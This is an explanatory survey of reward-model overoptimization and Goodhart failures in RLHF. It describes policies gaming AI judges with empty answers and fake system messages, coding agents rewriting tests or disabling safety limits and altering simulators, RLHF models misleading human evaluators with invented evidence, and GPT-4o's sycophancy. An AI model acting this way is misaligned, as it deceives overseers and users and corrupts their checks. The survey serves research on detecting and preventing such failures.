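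### When the gold standard is also a model

Most of these experiments define true quality as the score of another AI model, the gold model, so they cannot detect mistakes that the proxy and the gold model share. A policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, which counts as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models may make their setting unrepresentative, and that the setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

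One sample question in the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten draws, the proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000 draws, it selected an answer about how potholes let in water and damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, so quality rose by the experiment's definition.

Raychev and colleagues face the same difficulty. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79 per cent of human-written story pairs, but this is little evidence of how well it judges stories from a heavily optimized policy. They repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, and the result was inconclusive.

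Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human labelers, so it is not an artifact of using models as judges. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which presents a simulator of human feedback, also reports the pattern with human preferences. Its simulated annotators reproduced the pattern only when their choices varied as people's do, so gold models that always give the same verdict may understate the problem. Researchers have done little to test the exact formulas against human judgments, which are too expensive to collect in such numbers.

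### Retraining the reward model

All the fitted curves for a separate reward model describe a fixed one, but developers often retrain theirs on the latest policy's outputs. If a and b stay the same and distances add up from round to round, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, with retraining between them, raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k.

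Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 410 million. They gathered preferences on 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. After the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. The formula of Aouad and colleagues gives a useful limit of 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons, which again shows that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n.

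The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in later rounds, most of all when Wolf and colleagues kept the comparisons from every round. Progress slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best results came from restarting each round with the original policy. When they instead continued from the latest one, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth despite the retrained reward models. By then, optimizing against earlier reward models had removed much of the variety from the policy's outputs, which left later training little to select from.

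## Which kinds of overseer error grow under optimization

In most of these experiments, true quality rose and then fell. Only some kinds of overseer error can cause such a fall, so the kind of error matters at least as much as how often it occurs.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

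### Four types of failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types, which often occur together.

- *Regressional*: the score contains noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise. A hurried rater gives some mediocre answers high marks by accident, and best-of-n tends to pick them.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches outputs for which the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. A reward model trained on ordinary summaries may have learned that detail is good, and may keep rewarding detail in a text too dense to read. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this type as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change is sharp.
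- *Causal*: the score depends on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals manipulates the measure. A coding agent may rewrite the tests that score it, a pattern that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list among current forms of reward hacking.

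Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their fitted curves might fail for models capable of them.

### Noise that takes a fixed share of the gain

Let V be an output's true reward, X the overseer's error and U = V + X the score. Suppose V and X vary independently across the starting policy's outputs and both follow normal distributions. Among outputs with score u, the average true reward is

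E[V | U = u] = E[V] + s · (u − E[U]), where s = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

The share of any proxy gain that is real is s. If true reward and error each have a variance of 1, s is one half. The highest-scoring of 10,000 draws then has a proxy score about 5.4 above average and a true reward about 2.7 above average. If the error has a variance of 9 instead, s is one tenth, and the same selection raises the proxy score by 12.2 and the true reward by 1.2.

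However noisy this overseer is, stronger selection still raises true reward. The developer gets less than the score promised, but no less than before.

If V and X are jointly normal, correlation between them changes the slope of the line to (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/Var(U). True reward rises at every level of selection if the slope is positive and falls from the start if it is negative, so a straight line cannot match the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, which rise and then fall. Explaining those curves requires an error whose relation to quality changes as scores increase.

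### Heavy-tailed errors

One such error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Personal wealth has heavy tails, and the richest people have many thousands of times the average. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, because human height has light tails.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward's, score and true reward are negatively correlated among the highest scores. For example, if true reward is light-tailed with a standard deviation of 1 and the density of large errors falls in proportion to 1/x⁴, outputs with a high score u have a true reward that is, on average, about 4/u above the starting average. This gain is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.1 at a score of 40, because the highest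 scores come almost entirely from large errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail to limit the harm from heavy-tailed errors. Their construction takes all outputs that score above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, at a cost of roughly

(c/t) · ln[(c/t)/Pr(U > t)] nats.

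When scores have a heavy tail, the logarithm of 1/P(score > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence required for a fixed average gain approaches zero as the threshold t rises. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and the policy must raise its average score by 10 points. This requires about 0.15 nats with a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats with a threshold of a million. If the score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 50 nats.

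In the policy with the lowest KL divergence, only one output in 100,000 comes from above the threshold. If true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. The developer sees a large gain in score with almost no KL divergence, but the outputs are no better than those of the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although their theorem says that true reward fails to improve, not that it falls below its starting level.

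The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow, which leaves room for true improvement. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed limit on KL divergence, because once the score is very high, a policy within the limit raises its score more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

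They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores of 30,000 random strings. The larger model's scores of random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Using the best one in 1 per cent of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is moderate evidence that those two models have light-tailed errors, but there are more than 10^2000 strings of the length searched, and samples of this size cannot reveal rare extremes.

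A developer can rule out heavy tails by limiting the range of scores, as a pass-or-fail test does. But a policy can still produce a wrongly accepted answer every time, and the limit can create new errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### Light-tailed errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor cancels out of the average true reward, so the policy gets the same average true reward as if the developer had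 optimized V directly with the same penalty, although it moves further from the starting policy.

Independence is a strong requirement, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overseer judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but when the true reward is between −1 and 1, it adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.

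Keeping the 37 per cent of outputs with the highest scores gives an average true reward of 0.74. Keeping the top 1.8 per cent gives only 0.32, because most of these are middling outputs whose scores were inflated by chance. The average climbs towards 1, the highest true reward in the middling range, under still stronger selection. The paper puts this limit at 0, but the highest scores go mostly to outputs near the top of that range. Stronger selection can therefore more than halve the average true reward even when the overseer's errors have no bias and no heavy tails.

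Kwa and colleagues also favor this kind of dependence as the explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They add that the reward models in that experiment might have had heavy-tailed errors that open models lack. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### Proxies that are safe to optimize without limit

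*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) asks which proxies would be safe under any amount of optimization. It calls a proxy *hackable* if some policy A has higher proxy reward than another policy B but lower true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner.

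That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, policy A might clean only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. A has the higher proxy reward (1 versus 0.9) but cleans fewer rooms on average (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If policies can give actions any probabilities, as language models can, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. To see why, suppose policies A and B have the same proxy reward but B is truly better. Mixing a small amount of a policy with a higher proxy reward into A makes A score higher than B on the proxy, while B remains truly better. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are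 nearly deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, since for any such list, apart from trivial cases, some proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

This means the size claim can't be defended by showing that an overseer is accurate enough to be safe under unlimited optimization. It does not show that the risk is large. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable proxies need not be hacked, and that their definition of hackability also includes harmless conflicts. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that scores badly at dishwashing but solves climate change. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before use.

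In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) try to predict where an agent will fall short. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the overseer measures only some of them. To the extent that the agent responds to the score, it puts less effort into the unmeasured aspects than the designer would choose.

They argue that tools make this worse, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality to check, one for each tool and one for each pair, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Designers who add five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050.

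Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal division of effort, so their theorem does not predict that true quality falls below its starting level. They also treat effort on each aspect of quality as separate, but some work improves measured and unmeasured quality together, as when a programmer passes a test by writing correct code.

### Why true reward can turn down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why optimizing a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The set of all achievable frequencies forms a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two disagree.

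Suppose an answer has x units of confidence and y units of accuracy. The overseer scores x + y, the designer wants only y, and the policy cannot make x + 2y larger than 3. Training that starts at zero and follows the steepest route raises both equally until each reaches 1, where the policy meets its limit. The policy can still raise the score by giving up one unit of accuracy for every two units of confidence it gains. It ends with confidence at 3 and accuracy at 0, so the score has risen from 2 to 3 while the true reward has fallen from 1 to 0.

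The overseer's formula stays the same throughout training. At first, the policy can improve every quality at once, so a rough measure is good enough. When it can no longer do that, it has to trade one quality for another, and the overseer's error about their relative value determines which one it gives up.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the score gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 71 per cent of the steepest rate. Movement along the limit gains 32 per cent of that rate, so the rule stops training with accuracy at its peak. If a designer had wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 26 per cent, and training would have continued until all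 the accuracy was lost.

They tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Stopping early prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against the worst true reward within the angle. The rule also needs a bound on disagreement over all possible behaviour, which an error rate measured on ordinary outputs does not provide.

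### What correlation at the start can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the correlation r between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, which a designer has a better chance of measuring. It calls a positively correlated proxy hackable if maximizing it gives lower true reward than the starting policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is correlated with short journeys when people drive normally. But a policy trained to raise average speed made self-driving cars block motorway entrances, which kept motorway traffic fast and left other drivers stuck.

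Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', so a useful proxy can satisfy it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that one method of correcting a reward function with feedback produces a reward that is not hackable in this sense.

To get their own guarantee, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A policy at a chi-squared divergence of χ² from the start can change the remainder's average by at most √χ². Therefore

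true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Suppose r is 0.9 and scores are normally distributed. For best-of-n, χ² is at most n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The formula then guarantees a true gain of 0.71 standard deviations for best-of-10, 0.11 for best-of-50 and nothing for best-of-60. The guarantee disappears at large n because χ² grows roughly in proportion to n, while the average score grows only with the square root of ln n.

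If the errors were independent normal noise, best-of-50 with the same correlation would gain about 2.0 standard deviations. A high initial correlation can therefore lead to either a large improvement or almost none, depending on errors that the correlation does not describe.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend keeping the situations an agent reaches close to those its starting policy reached. Limiting changes to individual actions can fail. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The true reward in that simulation, in thousands, was −72.6 for the starting policy and fell to −599 after unrestricted training on the proxy. Penalizing changes to individual actions gave −73.4 at best, while a chi-squared penalty on changes to situations and actions together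 gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

The improvement was much smaller for a language model trained on a learned reward. The chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the usual KL penalty gave 16.81, compared with 16.37 at the start and 9.16 without a penalty. In every environment, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose which penalty strength to report, but a designer would not have that reward. The language experiment used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality, and that model also proved hackable under enough optimization pressure.

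### How much a designer would have to specify

These limits do not apply to the agent that Marklund and colleagues study, which knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes, such as the complete future record of a company's software, and not on how the agent brought them about.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the highest expected true reward from a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. The *primordial value* is the highest expected true reward from perfectly optimizing a reward function that reflects no such knowledge. They place a safety threshold between the two values and call anything below it catastrophic.

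A humanoid robot illustrates the difference between behaving randomly and optimizing a random objective. If a random neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there, and the world stays as people have arranged it. Random behaviour is safe in this account because large-scale harm requires competence. But if a superintelligent robot maximizes a random function of its camera images, it does whatever it takes to produce the highest-scoring images.

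It is also safe partly by definition, since the threshold cannot exceed the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that the gap between the two reference points is wide. In their simplest worked case, they assume that random policies are more likely to be safe than random outcomes.

Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward to keep such an agent above the threshold:

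information ≥ (1/p) · D.

Here p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with a probability slightly above the primordial value.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The agent in effect goes down the proxy's ranking until it finds an outcome it can reach. If each outcome is reachable with probability p, the agent goes through about 1/p of them, so the designer must ensure that roughly the top 1/p outcomes are safe.

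For instance, if the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs about 9 billion bits. A person's choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would fall short by a factor of 30,000. Information from other sources, such as text about what people value, would also count towards the total.

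Marklund and colleagues' estimate is far higher. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. But writing down a complete outcome takes much more information than identifying a safe one. If one outcome in a million were safe, 20 bits would be enough to identify one, however long its full description. The terabyte figure would be right only if safe outcomes were almost inconceivably rare. Safe outcomes might be that rare among arbitrary strings of logs and messages, most of which describe no working company, but the theorem does not establish this.

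The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes so that rewards are identical within a group and independent between groups. They argue that 1/p stays as large because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a broad group, such as all futures in which people still control a working power grid, might be reachable in nearly every environment, which would make 1/p close to 1. The strength of the result therefore depends on how far a reward model can generalize about what people want, which the paper leaves to future work.

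The theorem also assumes that the agent explicitly maximizes the proxy and that the proxy is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. But developers usually stop training after a limited time and freeze the policy, which does not explicitly maximize anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as designers watch the agent act and as the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of.

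They describe a coding agent for a power grid whose score depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but could not list every other way of raising the score.

Their last theorem explains why limiting capability helps. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount improves on the contemporary value if the agent optimizes it weakly enough. The theorem requires that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. At very low optimization pressure, the change in true reward is proportional to the covariance between proxy and true reward across those policies, so even a slight positive correlation is useful. The theorem proves only that a suitable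 level of pressure exists, so the designer still needs to know when to stop.

### What an error rate leaves out

These results divide overseer errors by what a designer has to know in order to limit the harm.

| Kind of error | Effect of stronger optimization | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The same offset for every output; light-tailed noise independent of quality | True reward keeps rising, by less than the score if there is noise | Independence from true quality |
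| Disagreement within a known angle, or with a known correlation at the start; a rare flaw of known frequency | True reward can fall | A limit on how far the policy moves, in the measure that the bound uses |
| Heavy-tailed errors; errors tied to features that a policy can learn; manipulation of the overseer | Errors can account for all further gains in score | Knowledge of where the errors are, or a limit on what the policy can do |

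An overseer's error rate on ordinary answers does not show whether its errors will grow under optimization. Suppose two overseers each wrongly accept one bad answer in 1,000 on a test of ordinary answers. The first errs at random each time it scores an answer. Every bad answer has the same chance of being accepted, so training cannot teach a policy to get them accepted more often. The second errs whenever an answer contains a certain phrase, and training against it can raise the rate to 100 per cent once the policy has learned the phrase.

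## Which defects trained policies find in AI judges and human evaluators

Training can reward only outputs that the policy produces, so policies exploit only some of an AI judge's many flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether developers can predict before training which flaw a policy will exploit first.

### Predicting the first exploit

The policy, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. An AI judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program also checked the answers, but its results did not affect training.

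Earlier researchers had found that such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind, including stray punctuation, bare claims to be correct, imitation system messages, and the opening words of a solution alone. For each pattern, they picked one typical wording and measured each judge's *false-positive rate*, which is how often it accepted that wording across 471 problems. They also drew thousands of answers from each starting policy to see how often it produced each pattern.

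They report exposure, the product of these two rates, per training step of 256 answers, so it equals the number of rewarded empty answers a developer should expect in the first step.

Without seeding, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 samples matched any of the 14 patterns of empty answer, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all 19. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns by first training the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so a pattern's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled a judge.

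The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps against seven judges, including three unseeded control runs. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two.

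These 12 runs started from three seeded policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, are a cleaner test. In each, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose the patterns so that one had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher frequency or the higher false-positive rate. Exposure correctly predicted the outcome in all six runs. The table shows two of them, both against the same judge.

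| Run | Pattern | Share of starting policy's answers | False-positive rate | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Exploited from step 60 |
| A | Claim of a proof, without any working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | Not exploited |
| B | Claim of a proof, without any working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Exploited from step 60 |
| B | Imitation system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | Not exploited |

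The judge accepted unsupported claims of a proof equally often in both runs. The policy learned to exploit this only in run B, where such claims were initially more than twice as common as in the other run.

Exposure also predicted timing. In the main runs, doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. False-positive rates alone still distinguished exploited patterns from unexploited ones fairly well. When one of each was drawn from anywhere in the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern had the higher false-positive rate 94 per cent of the time and the higher exposure 97 per cent of the time. Exposure has the largest advantage in predicting which of several serious flaws a policy will find first.

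### Accurate judges with exploitable flaws

One of the judges is a version of another with extra training in checking answers. On the policy's ordinary answers, the specialized judge had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the original. Yet policies exploited the specialized judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one of three. The extra training had made the judge worse at handling empty answers. It accepted two of the patterns on 63 and 61 per cent of problems, while the original accepted them on 13 and 37 per cent.

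No policy exploited xVerify, a small judge built for checking answers. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and its accuracy on ordinary answers was 0.985. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, was slightly more accurate at 0.987, yet policies exploited it in both of the two-pattern runs that used it. A developer choosing between these two judges by accuracy would have picked the exploitable one.

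Newer judges may have fewer of these flaws. Lyu and colleagues audited two models released in 2026. One accepted a single pattern on 84.7 per cent of problems and rejected nearly everything else. The other accepted no pattern on more than 1.5 per cent of problems, so they did not train a policy against it. But both audits covered only the 14 known patterns, and a larger policy might produce others.

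### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Every exploit occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted the empty answers equally often on both sets, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems.

The explanation lies in the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the policy writes eight answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer receives a weight of

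√[7(1 − q)/(8q)].

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20 per cent of answers on hard problems and about 64 per cent on easy ones, which gives an accepted answer a weight of about 1.9 and about 0.7 respectively. An empty answer that fools the judge therefore changes the policy much more when most of the other answers in its group have failed.

A pattern becomes more common during training only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. One that the judge accepts half the time therefore spreads on hard problems and declines on easy ones. Errors already make up more of the accepted answers on hard problems, and GRPO gives each accepted error more weight there. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference in results.

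### Second exploits and patches

In six runs, a second pattern rose after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. The same comparison with the group average explains this. At first, most answers in a group are honest failures, so any pattern that the judge accepts fairly often can grow, and the one with the highest exposure collects rewards fastest. Once that pattern fills most of the group, the average rises to the pattern's acceptance rate, so only something that the judge accepts more often can then gain.

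The second pattern must also survive until it can take over. In run A of the table, the unsupported claim of a proof had the higher false-positive rate, but the policy stopped producing it before that point. In another run, the takeover came only ten steps after the first exploit.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs.

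The experiment's main limitation is its use of seeding. None of the three unseeded control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps, although they used the most vulnerable judge and hard problems. The results show which flaw a policy exploits once it produces several of them fairly often, but not how often policies start producing them without seeding. The control runs are also weak evidence that unseeded policies are safe. If the fitted relation between exposure and timing held at an exposure of 0.03, far below the range that Lyu and colleagues tested, exploitation would begin after roughly 10,000 steps. Lyu and colleagues also report that Huang and colleagues saw a policy exploit one of these judges in separate training runs.

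### People as overseers

Every pattern in that experiment would look absurd to a person. To fool people, a policy has to produce wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made the first systematic attempt to measure whether ordinary training has this effect. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

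The researchers trained language models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. For the question task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they watched people check programs and found that people wrote about 2.4 simple tests for each one. They therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest available tests.

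They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, to judge the answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, or ten minutes for each program. They were paid more for correct verdicts. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their outputs more often and made more mistakes.

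| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

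The last column shows people's natural and induced error rates only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares outputs on the same questions. The induced rate is about one and a half times the natural rate in each row.

The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs after the model was trained, spending 558 seconds on average instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though those tests had never been used in training. The programs were also more tangled, which made them harder to check by reading. In the question task, the trained model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence to support them.

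Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less than under the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### A dispute about the training set-up

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In the question-answering task, the code cut each story so short that they estimate 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered. The reward models received none of the story. The policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not favour correct answers, so persuasiveness was the main thing left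 to improve. When they repeated the training, about 98 per cent of the policy's answers named the same letter, whatever the question.

They then corrected one of the three set-ups, the one with general chatbot preferences. With a newer model, the full stories and some reasoning before each answer, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the other two set-ups. In the programming task, they found milder cuts in about a third of the problems.

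Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that shortened inputs are common in practice and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real supervision, because people rarely have time to check a long document. The second argument is reasonable for the reward model, but it does not explain why the policy should also lack the story.

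The critique weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, especially for the question task. The measurements still stand, because the evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. In effect, Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a policy has almost no way to raise its reward by being correct. The hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' study were similar, because honest attempts usually failed and so seldom outcompeted empty answers. Debate and similar methods are meant for this situation.

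### Later evidence on human judgement

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied the selection of replies for their effect on people's opinions, on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with AI systems that tried to change their minds on political issues. One method used a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in belief. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model ranked highest.

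For two openly available models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Choosing the best of 12 shifts a policy by at most 1.6 nats per reply, so even light selection for persuasion measurably reduced accuracy. For models from leading companies, the gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies were more alike.

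False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A larger number of claims of fact did persuade people, and the methods that produced more claims tended to produce less accurate ones. This resembles the causal type of Goodhart failure, but the parallel with training for correctness is loose because the participants were reporting their opinions and nobody had asked them to check the claims.

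In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied human errors when no AI had been trained against the evaluators. They gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language, and let them question an AI system that the participants knew was right most of the time. The system's answers were right 75 per cent of the time and the participants' answers 71 per cent, so the participants would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

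In a second study, 106 people could spend about 20 minutes researching each question online, and about 74 per cent of their final answers were correct. After this research, they were more confident in the system's answers, even when those answers were wrong. In the first study, reading arguments for both sides made people less inclined to follow the system and seemed to help when it was wrong, but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy. According to the published version of the paper (2026), such results apply only to the simple methods tested.

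This deference makes human verdicts less useful for training, because evaluators who mostly repeat what the policy has told them provide little information about which of its answers deserve a reward.

### Flawed rewards in deployed products

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

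The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment. The update also changed the training data and the use of remembered conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

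OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small trial also went well because users liked the new version. The trial was not an independent check on the ratings, since both measured whether people were pleased with a reply soon after reading it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial results.

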